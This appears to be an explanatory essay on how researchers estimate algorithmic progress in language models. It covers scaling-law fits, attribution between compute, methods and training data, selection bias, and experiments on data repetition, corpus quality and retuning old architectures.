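The best-known study of this kind for language models is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Epoch AI published in 2024. A team led by Anson Ho and Tamay Besiroglu gathered more than 400 models tested on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, a long-used collection of English text. For about 231 of them, released from 2012 to 2023, the team had the loss, publication date, parameter count and training set size. They kept at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 of these.

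They started from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and let each passing year act like extra parameters and extra data. One can write the result as

L = E + A / (N·e^(nt))^α + B / (D·e^(dt))^β

- L is the loss, E the irreducible loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as before.
- A, B, α and β are constants that set how quickly the loss falls as the model and its training data grow.
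- t is the number of years since a chosen reference year.
- n and d are the yearly rates at which better methods make parameters and data go further.

If n is 0.7, for example, a model released one year later performs as if it had about twice as many parameters. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate n + d. If effective model size doubles every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

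Entering the N and D of a 2023 model but setting the year to 2019 gives the loss that a 2019 recipe should reach with 2023 resources. To match the 2023 model's loss, the 2019 recipe would need e^(4n) times as many parameters and e^(4d) times as much data, so the compute-equivalent gain is e^(4(n + d)). In Epoch AI's preferred fit, effective compute doubles every 8.4 months, which makes this gain about 52×. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to gains from 10× to 1,600×.

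The gain is the same at every scale because the factors that multiply N and D depend only on the date. Epoch AI tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged them by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. Some versions let the exponents α and β change over time, so that the gain could depend on scale. These predicted almost as well as the preferred version, so the fit provides little evidence on whether the gain is constant.

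The preferred version also leaves out the irreducible loss, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Epoch AI found that including the term hardly changed the doubling time. But without the term, the formula implies that an old recipe can match any new result with enough compute.

### Halving times of eight and nine months

The approach began with image classification. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) wanted to avoid measuring progress at a single accuracy threshold. They calculated that Hernandez and Brown's rate could vary about tenfold between easy and hard thresholds. Their formula predicts a network's accuracy on ImageNet from its compute, training data and year. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Nearly all the improvement came from better use of compute,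 and the yearly gain from better use of data was too small to distinguish from zero.

The dataset excludes later re-implementations of old networks, partly because these might benefit from newer software libraries. Its networks are therefore closer to what people built at the time than modern reconstructions would be.

For language models, Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. When the team pooled the ten best-predicting versions of the formula, the median was 7.8 months and the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months.

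The study's gain of 22,000× comes from extending the pooled trend from 2014 to 2023. The preferred fit's halving time of 8.4 months would give only about 7,400× over those nine years. A difference of a few weeks in the halving time therefore changes the total by a factor of three. Epoch AI cautioned that it had not observed a gain of even 10,000× in the data. It also said that the study provides no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one.

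The study estimated the Transformer's contribution separately, at 7.2×, with an interval of 3.3× to 45.7×. (It also cites Hernandez and Brown's figure of about 60×, which comes from translation.) The team assumed that using a Transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, and estimated that percentage at 4.6%. Under this assumption, the estimated advantage barely grows with compute, from 6.6× at 10²² FLOP to 7.2× at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the Transformer's true advantage grew over the years as training compute increased, much of that growth would appear in the formula as an effect of time.

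### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Both studies also split the improvement from one model to another into contributions from different factors. The size of each contribution depends on which factor one changes first, as in the comparison of old and new SAT solvers. Shapley values, from game theory, remove this dependence by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order.

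Suppose that a measure of error falls from 100 for an old model to 20 for a new one, and that a fitted formula supplies the other two numbers in this table:

| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 100 | 40 |
| New recipe | 60 | 20 |

If the compute changes first, it lowers the error by 60, and the new recipe then lowers it by another 20. If the recipe changes first, it lowers the error by 40, and the new compute lowers it by another 40. Averaging the two orders attributes 50 to compute and 30 to the recipe, so compute's share of the reduction is 62.5%.

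But the 40 in the table is a prediction of how the old recipe would perform with modern compute. Nobody has observed that performance, and it is what researchers want to find out. If the true value were 60, compute and the recipe would each get half the credit. Shapley shares therefore summarise a fitted formula and provide no independent evidence on how well an old system would scale.

For language models, Epoch AI attributed 60–95% of the gains to larger models and more data. These are some of its comparisons:

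| Older model | Newer model | Larger models and more data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher | 87% | 13% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

In image classification, by contrast, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed between 25% and 70% of the improvement to better algorithms in most comparisons. Methods can improve quickly and still account for a small share of progress. Epoch AI found no clear slowdown in methods after the Transformer appeared, and thought the most likely reason for the falling share was that spending on compute had grown even faster.

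### Compute and date rise together

The main weakness of this approach is that developers have used more compute almost every year while also improving their methods. If compute and the quality of methods had always risen in lockstep, no statistical analysis could separate their effects.

Suppose that every developer quadruples its compute each year and the reducible loss falls by 13% a year. Each row of this table fits those facts perfectly:

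| Exponent for compute | Yearly fall in loss due to compute | Yearly compute-equivalent gain from better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4.1% | 26× |
| 0.05 | 6.7% | 4× |
| 0.08 | 10.5% | 1.4× |

An estimate is possible because developers use different amounts of compute in the same year. But hardly anyone trained a language model with a very large compute budget in the early years, so the data contain almost no old recipes at high compute. The formula is least reliable for unusual combinations of date and compute, such as a 2019 recipe with a 2023 budget. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho likewise argues that data on released models do not really show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of the time.

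### Better methods at some developers than others

Comparing models from the same year works only if the amount of compute developers use is unrelated to the quality of their methods. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) argues that the two are probably related, because developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. Epoch AI's formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods.

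Developers with the most data may also have the best methods. If so, the formula attributes some of the benefit of their methods to their data and overestimates how much data helps. It then attributes too much of the improvement over time to growth in data, so the estimate of progress in methods is too low.

The bias could also go the other way. A developer with excellent methods may release a leading model without needing a huge dataset, while a weaker rival uses more data to keep up. The formula would then underestimate the benefit of data and overestimate progress in methods.

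Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from Epoch AI's study. He set true progress in the use of data at 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when better methods tended to go with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to go with smaller ones (a correlation of −0.5). He cautioned that the exact numbers depend on how much developers differ, which he had to assume.

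Whitfill infers the direction of the real bias from the exponent for data. Controlled experiments put it at around 0.37, whereas Epoch AI's fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly fall in loss divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too high. He called this a first-pass estimate.

The correction divides the growth rate by nine, which reduces the total gain of 22,000× far more than dividing the total itself by nine would. Applied to parameters as well as data, it would leave a total of only about 3×. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, in which the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM already exceeded 20× within the range they tested.

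The gap between 0.37 and 0.04 probably has other causes too. The experimental exponent comes from a formula that includes an irreducible loss term. Epoch AI's preferred formula omits that term, which makes the fitted exponent smaller. The omission would also tend to shrink the estimated yearly fall in loss, so the ratio between that fall and the exponent might change much less than ninefold. Epoch AI attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

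Ho nevertheless accepted the objection. He wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that the assumption of equal quality across developers was clearly false and that Whitfill's point was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, though it made little difference to the results.

### Holding the recipe fixed within a model family

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by measuring the effect of compute only among models with the same recipe. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) does this with three of Meta's Llama families, each containing four models of different sizes.

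They first combined 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. Then they assumed that

capability score = k·ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the recipe. They estimated k within each Llama family, used the average for all developers, and calculated how fast b had risen among the leading models. On average, k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, each year.

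The three families gave very different answers:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The formula can also estimate how much compute GPT-4's recipe would need to match GPT-5. GPT-4 scores 1.60, and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high reasoning setting. Closing that gap would take about 520 times GPT-4's original compute with the average k, 190 times with the k from Llama 2, and about 6,300 times with the k from Llama 3.1. All three estimates assume that OpenAI's recipe would scale as Meta's models did. They also count GPT-5's longer reasoning, which takes extra run-time compute, as part of its recipe.

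This method largely separates the effects of compute and date, but it still assumes that k is the same for old and new recipes. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that better methods might change k but said they had too little data to test this in detail.

### Separating developers from dates

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, deal with differences between developers more directly. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Their formula has a separate term for each major developer as well as for each of three periods:

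log-odds of a correct answer = constant + β·log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers, after a correction for guessing. The period term measures progress that all developers share, and the remainder covers what is specific to one model.

Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last, or roughly 3.4× a year. But all of the gain came between the first and second periods. Among the 122 models from major developers, the gain was about 2.2× and statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

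Differences between models were larger than this shared progress. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for compute and date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A researcher who wants to scale up "the recipe of 2023" therefore has to specify both the developer and the model.

At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% and, by their estimate, used about 5,000 times as much compute. According to the formula, that much extra compute alone would have raised Llama 2's score to about 89%, above GPT-4.5's.

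That result depends heavily on how much compute is assumed to help. When Mertens and colleagues fitted only the larger half of the major developers' models, the estimated benefit of a tenfold increase in compute fell from 0.789 to 0.467. With the lower value, the scaled-up Llama 2 would score about 71%. GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, since OpenAI has not published it. Leaving out models with such estimates did not change the study's main conclusion. However, no one has trained a model using the Llama 2 recipe with anything close to 5,000 times the compute.

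In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked at the best results instead of the average. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed, including models that outside developers had improved with post-training. They fitted this boundary in one period and checked whether it held in the next, using four periods, the last ending in March 2025. The boundary hardly moved on four of six benchmarks, but newer models kept exceeding it in mathematics.

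This suggests little progress at fixed compute on the four stable benchmarks, though the test is not very sensitive. Zhang and colleagues counted a boundary as stable if the share of models below it stayed within two percentage points of 98%, so the share above it could double from 2% to 4% and the boundary would still count as stable. The later periods also lasted only three months each. The result fits with that of Mertens and colleagues, who found no shared progress between their last two periods, but both teams relied mainly on the same public leaderboard.

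### A range from 1.1× to 300× a year

Published rates sometimes seem to agree more closely than this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three headline figures that correspond to halving times of about 8, 6 and 7½ months, and argues that the agreement is a coincidence because they measure different things:

- Epoch AI's eight months is about training compute. The post argues that it mostly reflects growing gains from two old changes, the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction.
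- The six months comes from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that efficiency improves about 4× a year. The post suspects that this includes engineering work that also appears in the growth of compute. If a company buys more chips, sees their utilisation fall from 60% to 40%, and then restores it to 60%, it might count the recovery as a 1.5× improvement in methods. Someone who also counts all the new chips would then count the same gain twice.
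- The figure of 7½ months comes from the falling cost of running models of a given quality. The post attributes this mainly to small models trained on the outputs of larger ones.

The post estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have contributed less than 10× since 2018. Its author claims no expertise in training language models and has no precise figure for better data or for methods that handle longer texts. The criticism of Amodei's figure is partly a guess about what he meant. But the distinction between training and running costs is clear, and a fall in running costs does not show how much training compute an old recipe would have needed.

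In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho found that published estimates ranged from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including their error margins. The lowest central estimates for pre-training were 3×, from two statistical studies, and the *Rosetta Stone* result was 6×. The catch-up analysis in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* had a median of 16×.

Ho's best guess of 10× a year (80% interval: 2× to 50×) counts post-training as well as pre-training. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his answer might change from one day to the next. He still thought improvement of several times a year was likely, since different approaches had all suggested it. He also compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used the same training compute but did far better on a broad knowledge test. That comparison implied improvement of 2× to 5× a year.

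He did not think new algorithms alone could explain a gain of 10× a year. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that rate would compound to a million-fold gain, which he found hard to believe given how similar the two designs are. This is one reason he attributed much of the gain to better data.

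## The training data an old system would have used

If Ho is right that much of the recent progress comes from better data, "GPT-2 with GPT-4's computing power" is an incomplete description because it doesn't specify what text the larger model would train on. GPT-2's training data is far too small for a run of that size, so the result depends on whether the model trains on that data repeatedly or on a larger set of text, and on how the larger set was selected.

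### How soon GPT-2's text runs out

At 20 tokens per parameter, OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens are enough to train a 450-million-parameter model in one pass. By the 6ND formula, that run takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 800,000 times as much. Since the optimal number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, a run of GPT-4's size would need about 8 trillion tokens, or some 900 passes through OpenWebText.

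The table repeats the calculation for larger corpora. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) lists the sizes of C4, the Pile, RefinedWeb and FineWeb. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) describes a selection of the best pages from FineWeb.

| Corpus | Tokens | Compute that uses it up in one pass | Passes needed at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 9 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 900 |
| C4 | 160 billion | 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 51 |
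| The Pile | 300 billion | 2.7 × 10²² FLOP | 27 |
| RefinedWeb | 600 billion | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 14 |
| Ultra-FineWeb (English part) | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 8 |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Less than 1 |

C4 dates from 2019, so GPT-2's makers could have built something similar, but they would still have needed about 50 passes over it. Raw text is plentiful. Li and colleagues extracted 240 trillion tokens from pre-2023 pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive. But OpenWebText contains only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and nobody could make it 900 times larger without loosening that rule. Scaling up GPT-2's data therefore means either repeating it or changing the selection rule.

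### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on repeated text, using GPT-2's architecture. They found that a few passes do almost no harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters had only 0.5% higher loss after four passes through 44 billion tokens than after one pass through 178 billion. Further passes help less and less, which they describe with the formula

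D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant R* is about 15, so D′ cannot exceed 16 times U. For OpenWebText, the limit is about 144 billion tokens. With that much data, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts a loss of no less than about 2.0 for a model of any size. It predicts about 1.84 for GPT-4's compute and 8 trillion fresh tokens. These numbers are rough because they combine constants from two studies.

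They also underestimate the harm of repetition, because in this formula extra passes never make a model worse. In practice, a model that rereads its text too often memorises it and gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, account for this by adding a penalty to the scaling law. In its simplest form, the penalty is P·R·N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of repeats, N is the number of parameters and U is the amount of unique text. The penalty would be very large for a model with 400 billion parameters that reads 9 billion tokens 900 times, because both R and N/U would be high.

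*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) also found that larger models tolerate less repetition. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes through the data fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

Researchers disagree about how much compute is useful for training on a fixed text. With 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss by using around 7,000 times the compute of the best single-pass run. Chai and Xiong predict that for corpora of 0.5 to 1.5 billion tokens, the loss stops improving after five or six passes if the model grows along with the number of passes. For OpenWebText, a factor of 7,000 would put the limit near 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, while five and a half passes would put it near 7 × 10²⁰. The lower figure may be too low, since *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports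 that larger corpora can be repeated more times. Even the higher figure is less than a hundredth of GPT-4's compute.

The limit also depends on the training settings. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which makes it harder for the model to memorise its data. Lovelace and colleagues trained models on 250 million unique tokens with the standard amount of weight decay and with ten times as much, choosing the model size and number of passes over the data separately for each setting. The table gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

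| Training compute | Standard weight decay | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 23.13 | 20.34 |

With the standard weight decay, doubling the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP made the result slightly worse, but with stronger weight decay the models kept improving. So an unchanged training recipe can run out of useful text at a scale where changing one setting would let the models keep improving.

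In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They combined weight decay up to about 30 times the usual strength with ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. If the same factor applied to OpenWebText, its 9 billion tokens would be equivalent to about 47 billion, still less than 1% of the 8 trillion that a model trained with GPT-4's compute would need.

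### Why loss can't compare different corpora

A scaled-up GPT-2 would therefore need different text, and researchers would have to judge how much of any improvement came from that text. Loss is a poor measure for this because, if each model predicts held-out text from its own corpus, the model with the easier text gets the lower loss without necessarily being more capable. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand et al., 2024) trained models of the same sizes on six corpora, including web pages and computer code, and found that both the irreducible loss and the benefit of extra compute differed between corpora.

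Testing every model on the same text still favors a corpus that resembles that text. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that when a model predicts text unlike its training data, its loss can level off well above the loss of a model trained directly on that text. A corpus of web pages could therefore rank above a corpus of code on one test text and below it on another.

Loss works for comparing recipes trained on the same text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,000 saved models to study how loss on general text relates to performance on test questions. Replacing a Transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, barely changed the relation, but changing the training text shifted it substantially. Gundlach and colleagues could therefore compare LSTMs with Transformers by loss, but their experiments cannot measure the contribution of better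 data.

Researchers compare corpora by giving test questions to models trained on them. They can count correct answers or measure the probability a model gives to the correct answer. The probability changes more smoothly, since it can rise long before the correct answer becomes the model's top choice. With either measure, the estimated value of a corpus depends on the choice of test.

### How much corpora differ

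Li and colleagues built *DataComp-LM* to compare training corpora. Participants choose the text, then train the same models with the same code and compute. In one experiment, Li and colleagues used a simple classifier to rate web pages by their resemblance to a set of good examples, and kept the top-rated 10%. They then trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens of the filtered text. They scored it by its average over 22 tasks, on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100.

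| Examples of good text | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenWebText2, a larger successor to OpenWebText | 34.7 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| A mixture like the one used for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations | 41.0 |

A team in 2019 could have used the Reddit forum, but the collection of instructions did not exist yet. The gap between 34.7 and 41.0 comes entirely from the choice of examples, since the pages, classifier and recipe were the same. A scaled-up GPT-2 trained on text chosen by the standards of its time might therefore do noticeably worse than one trained on the same amount of text chosen by later standards.

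Converting such gaps into compute gives different answers on different tests. Li and colleagues compared a model trained on 276 billion tokens of their best corpus with Meta's Llama 2 7B, which used about seven times as much compute:

| Test | Model with the new corpus | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 50.8 | 45.8 |
| Average of 22 tasks | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Average of 53 tasks | 31.8 | 34.1 |

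The saving was more than 7× on MMLU, about 7× on the 22 tasks, and less on the full set. When Li and colleagues deleted the MMLU questions and answer options they found in the corpus, the score did not fall, so leaked questions probably don't explain the result. The two models' recipes also differ slightly, though both are standard Transformers.

### Old and new recipes with old and new text

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really data progress. By his account, Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs far better. He thinks developers would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3 using text like Llama 2's, even with an unlimited supply of it. He also expected a model of GPT-4's size to do much worse than GPT-4 if trained on text like GPT-3's,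 even with enough of it.

Millidge attributed the difference mainly to text written or generated for tasks that developers want models to do, such as mathematics, coding and exam questions. Llama 2 might still answer questions about obscure forum posts better, but benchmarks don't cover them. If he is right, the compute needed with an old corpus could be enormous for popular benchmarks and much smaller for other tasks.

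He admitted that he had no detailed evidence and that his case was "theoretically just vibes". He proposed training an old and a new recipe on both old and new text with the same compute, and said he would bet that the text mattered more than the recipe.

Patel and Han published a larger version of this experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one public recipe and one public corpus, starting with GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText and ending with the recipe of the open model OLMo 2 and Ultra-FineWeb. They trained models on combinations of these, all with GPT-2's tokenizer, and measured the gains as follows:

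1. At each of five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, train models of several sizes and keep the size with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus.
2. Score the chosen model on OLMES, a standard way of running ten multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and factual knowledge, which *OLMES* (2024) introduced.
3. Plot the scores against compute.
4. Find the least compute with which a newer recipe or corpus matches the older one's score. The ratio of the two budgets is the gain.

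At 10¹⁹ FLOP, efficiency rose 12.0× from data and 3.7× from recipes between 2019 and 2025, or about 3.6 and 1.9 doublings, so Millidge would have won his bet at this scale. But Patel and Han did not test synthetic text or text that experts write for particular tasks, so we can't infer much from their result about the kind of data he considered most important.

The 12.0× comes from training down, so we can't use it to infer how much compute OpenWebText would need to match Ultra-FineWeb. The experiment also hardly tests the effect of corpus size, because at 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 5.8 billion tokens, less than OpenWebText contains. The gain therefore comes from better text. At larger compute budgets, OpenWebText would also run out of tokens.

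Newer corpora did not always do better. The Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because it includes research papers, code, legal opinions and patents, which help little on these tests. A coding test might reverse the order. The 2025 gain also depends on which corpus represents the year. Li and colleagues found that their own corpus beat FineWeb-Edu, also from 2024, with half the training tokens. The choice between them can therefore change the measured gain by more than a factor of two, which is more than Patel and Han's average gain from data of 1.51× a year.

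### Why the two gains don't multiply

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent. They scored all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and found that a model that adds one number for the recipe to one for the corpus explains 88% of the variance in scores.

If the compute gains were independent too, the newest recipe and corpus together would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times, as efficient as the oldest pair. But Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57× a year, which compounds to about 15× over six years. Their error range of 1.49× to 1.65× a year compounds to 11× to 20× over the same period.

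Scores can add up even when compute gains do not multiply, because converting points into compute depends on how steeply the score rises. In an invented example, four combinations all score 28% at 10¹⁶ FLOP, barely above guessing, and then improve by a fixed number of points with each tenfold increase in compute:

| Combination | Points per tenfold increase | Score at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Compute needed for 40% | Gain |
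|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, old text | 4 | 40% | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1× |
| New recipe, old text | 5 | 43% | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 4× |
| Old recipe, new text | 6 | 46% | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10× |
| New recipe, new text | 7 | 49% | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 19× |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the new recipe adds 3 points, the new text adds 6, and together they add exactly 9. The corresponding compute gains are 4× for the recipe and 10× for the text, but 19× for both together, which is less than their product of 40×. All four combinations of recipe and text start at the same score, so the best one has the steepest curve, and on a steeper curve the same number of points corresponds to a smaller factor of compute.

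At 4 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 2019 recipe and text would need about 180 times as much compute to reach 49%. Measured this way, the separate gains are 5.6× for the recipe and 32× for the text. They multiply to 180× because every conversion uses the same curve. Patel and Han's joint gain of 15× could therefore greatly understate how much compute the old pair would need to match the 2025 pair.

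Real curves are rarely so simple. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that test performance closely followed a linear scaling trend in only 39% of the cases they examined. Noise may also explain part of the gap between 15× and 44×, since Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations only once. Or the improvements may overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the architecture changes they tested.

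### Better text or more text

Patel and Han expect better text to matter less for larger models. Poor text takes up a small model's limited capacity, whereas a large model may be able to learn from a huge, untidy corpus without losing much. Li and colleagues found that ten ways to select data ranked similarly for models with 412 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.84. This is some evidence that small experiments can show which methods will work best for larger models, but the gain in compute could still change with model size.

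Most of the corpora Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, so stricter filtering also leaves less text, which developers then have to repeat more often. At GPT-4's compute, training would take about eight passes over the English part of Ultra-FineWeb. By Chai and Xiong's formula, at 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens are worth on average less than half as much as fresh ones after about five and a half passes. The full FineWeb has lower average quality but fifteen times as many tokens, so it might be the better choice at that scale.

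## Tuning and engineering an old system at a new scale

After settling on the training text, researchers who scale up an old system still have to choose its training settings. The original developers chose settings for the model sizes and computers of their time, and those settings may work badly in a much larger run. The old system's performance at the new scale therefore depends on how thoroughly researchers retune it and which later discoveries they use.

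### Settings that depend on size

A learning rate that works for a small network can make training fail in a larger one. Developers must also choose the batch size (how much text the network processes before each update), the initialization (the random values the parameters start from) and the number of layers.

*Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014) used different settings for LSTMs of different sizes. The initial parameters were between −0.1 and 0.1 in a network with 200 units per layer, between −0.05 and 0.05 with 650 units, and between −0.04 and 0.04 with 1,500. The range is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the width, but three values are weak evidence for a rule. Anyone who builds an LSTM with 100,000 units per layer has to decide whether to follow this pattern.

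Dropout can change from harmful to helpful at a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues got better results from a small LSTM without it. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), a much larger LSTM trained on a billion-word collection had a perplexity of 37.9 without dropout and 32.2 with it. Since dropout prevents memorization, the best amount probably depends on how large the network is relative to its text.

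### Retuned LSTMs overtake newer designs

By 2017, researchers had reported much better results from several newer recurrent networks than from the LSTM. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retrained the LSTM and two of the newer networks with an automatic tuner, which searched for the best learning rate, weight decay, dropout rates and division of parameters within the network. The table gives test perplexity on Penn Treebank for models with about 24 million parameters.

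| Design | As first published | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell, a design found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Its lead over the NAS cell is small, but Melis and colleagues estimated from repeated runs that a difference of 1.0 is statistically robust. They thought the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more, which is hard to avoid when developing a new model.

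Settings tuned on one dataset also transferred badly to another. On WikiText-2, which is about twice the size of Penn Treebank and has a larger vocabulary, a one-layer LSTM with the Penn Treebank settings had a perplexity of 76.3. Retuning lowered it to 65.9.

But the retuned LSTM includes two techniques, published in 2016, that the 2014 LSTM lacked. It uses the same table of numbers for reading words and predicting them, and its dropout switches off the same units at every word. Without the shared table, perplexity rises from 58.3 to 63.2, and without the newer dropout it rises to 64.5. Melis and colleagues did not remove both at once, but if the two increases add together, perplexity would be about 69, a little over halfway back to the 2014 model's 78.4.

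The original 78.4 is too pessimistic for a 2014 LSTM with more compute, because its makers could have used some of the extra compute to try more settings. The 58.3 relies on ideas that nobody had published at the time. A figure near 69 would be a reasonable compromise, but it is an estimate, and it still includes other choices from 2017.

Gundlach and colleagues based their LSTM on the settings of Melis and colleagues but trained it with AdamW and a cosine learning-rate schedule, as they did their Modern Transformer. The LSTM therefore has a newer schedule than the Retro Transformer. This probably made little difference, since the choice of schedule was worth less than 1.05× in their tests, though they ran those tests on a Transformer.

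### A schedule worth as much as a new design

The learning-rate schedule mattered much more when Hernandez and Brown measured how little compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet. With the suggested schedule, many networks reached the target at exactly epoch 31, when the learning rate dropped tenfold. They replaced the sudden drops with a smooth decline, which often raised the measured efficiency 2–4× without meaningfully changing final accuracy. For comparison, the step from GoogLeNet to MobileNet v1 raised efficiency about 2.6×.

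AlexNet kept its original schedule. This was probably fair, because its target was its own final accuracy, and smoothing the schedule barely changed the final accuracy of the other networks. A larger problem is that the suggested settings weren't chosen to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly, so they could mislead when used to measure that, even if they worked well for their original purpose.

### Plain gradient descent against Adam

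Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all parameters, while Adam adjusts the step for each parameter according to its recent gradients. For years, researchers thought training a Transformer language model practically required Adam. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, looked for settings in which SGD would work. They trained a 160-million-parameter Transformer on 1.3 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate and momentum (which carries part of each update over to the next) for both optimizers.

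| Passages of 512 tokens per update | Number of updates | Perplexity with Adam | Perplexity with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 40,000 | 28.77 | 30.76 |
| 256 | 10,000 | 28.20 | 33.08 |
| 1,024 | 2,500 | 29.36 | 65.94 |

All six runs used the same amount of text and nearly the same compute. SGD looks far worse than Adam with large batches, but most of the gap disappears with small ones. In longer runs with even smaller batches, SGD beat Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

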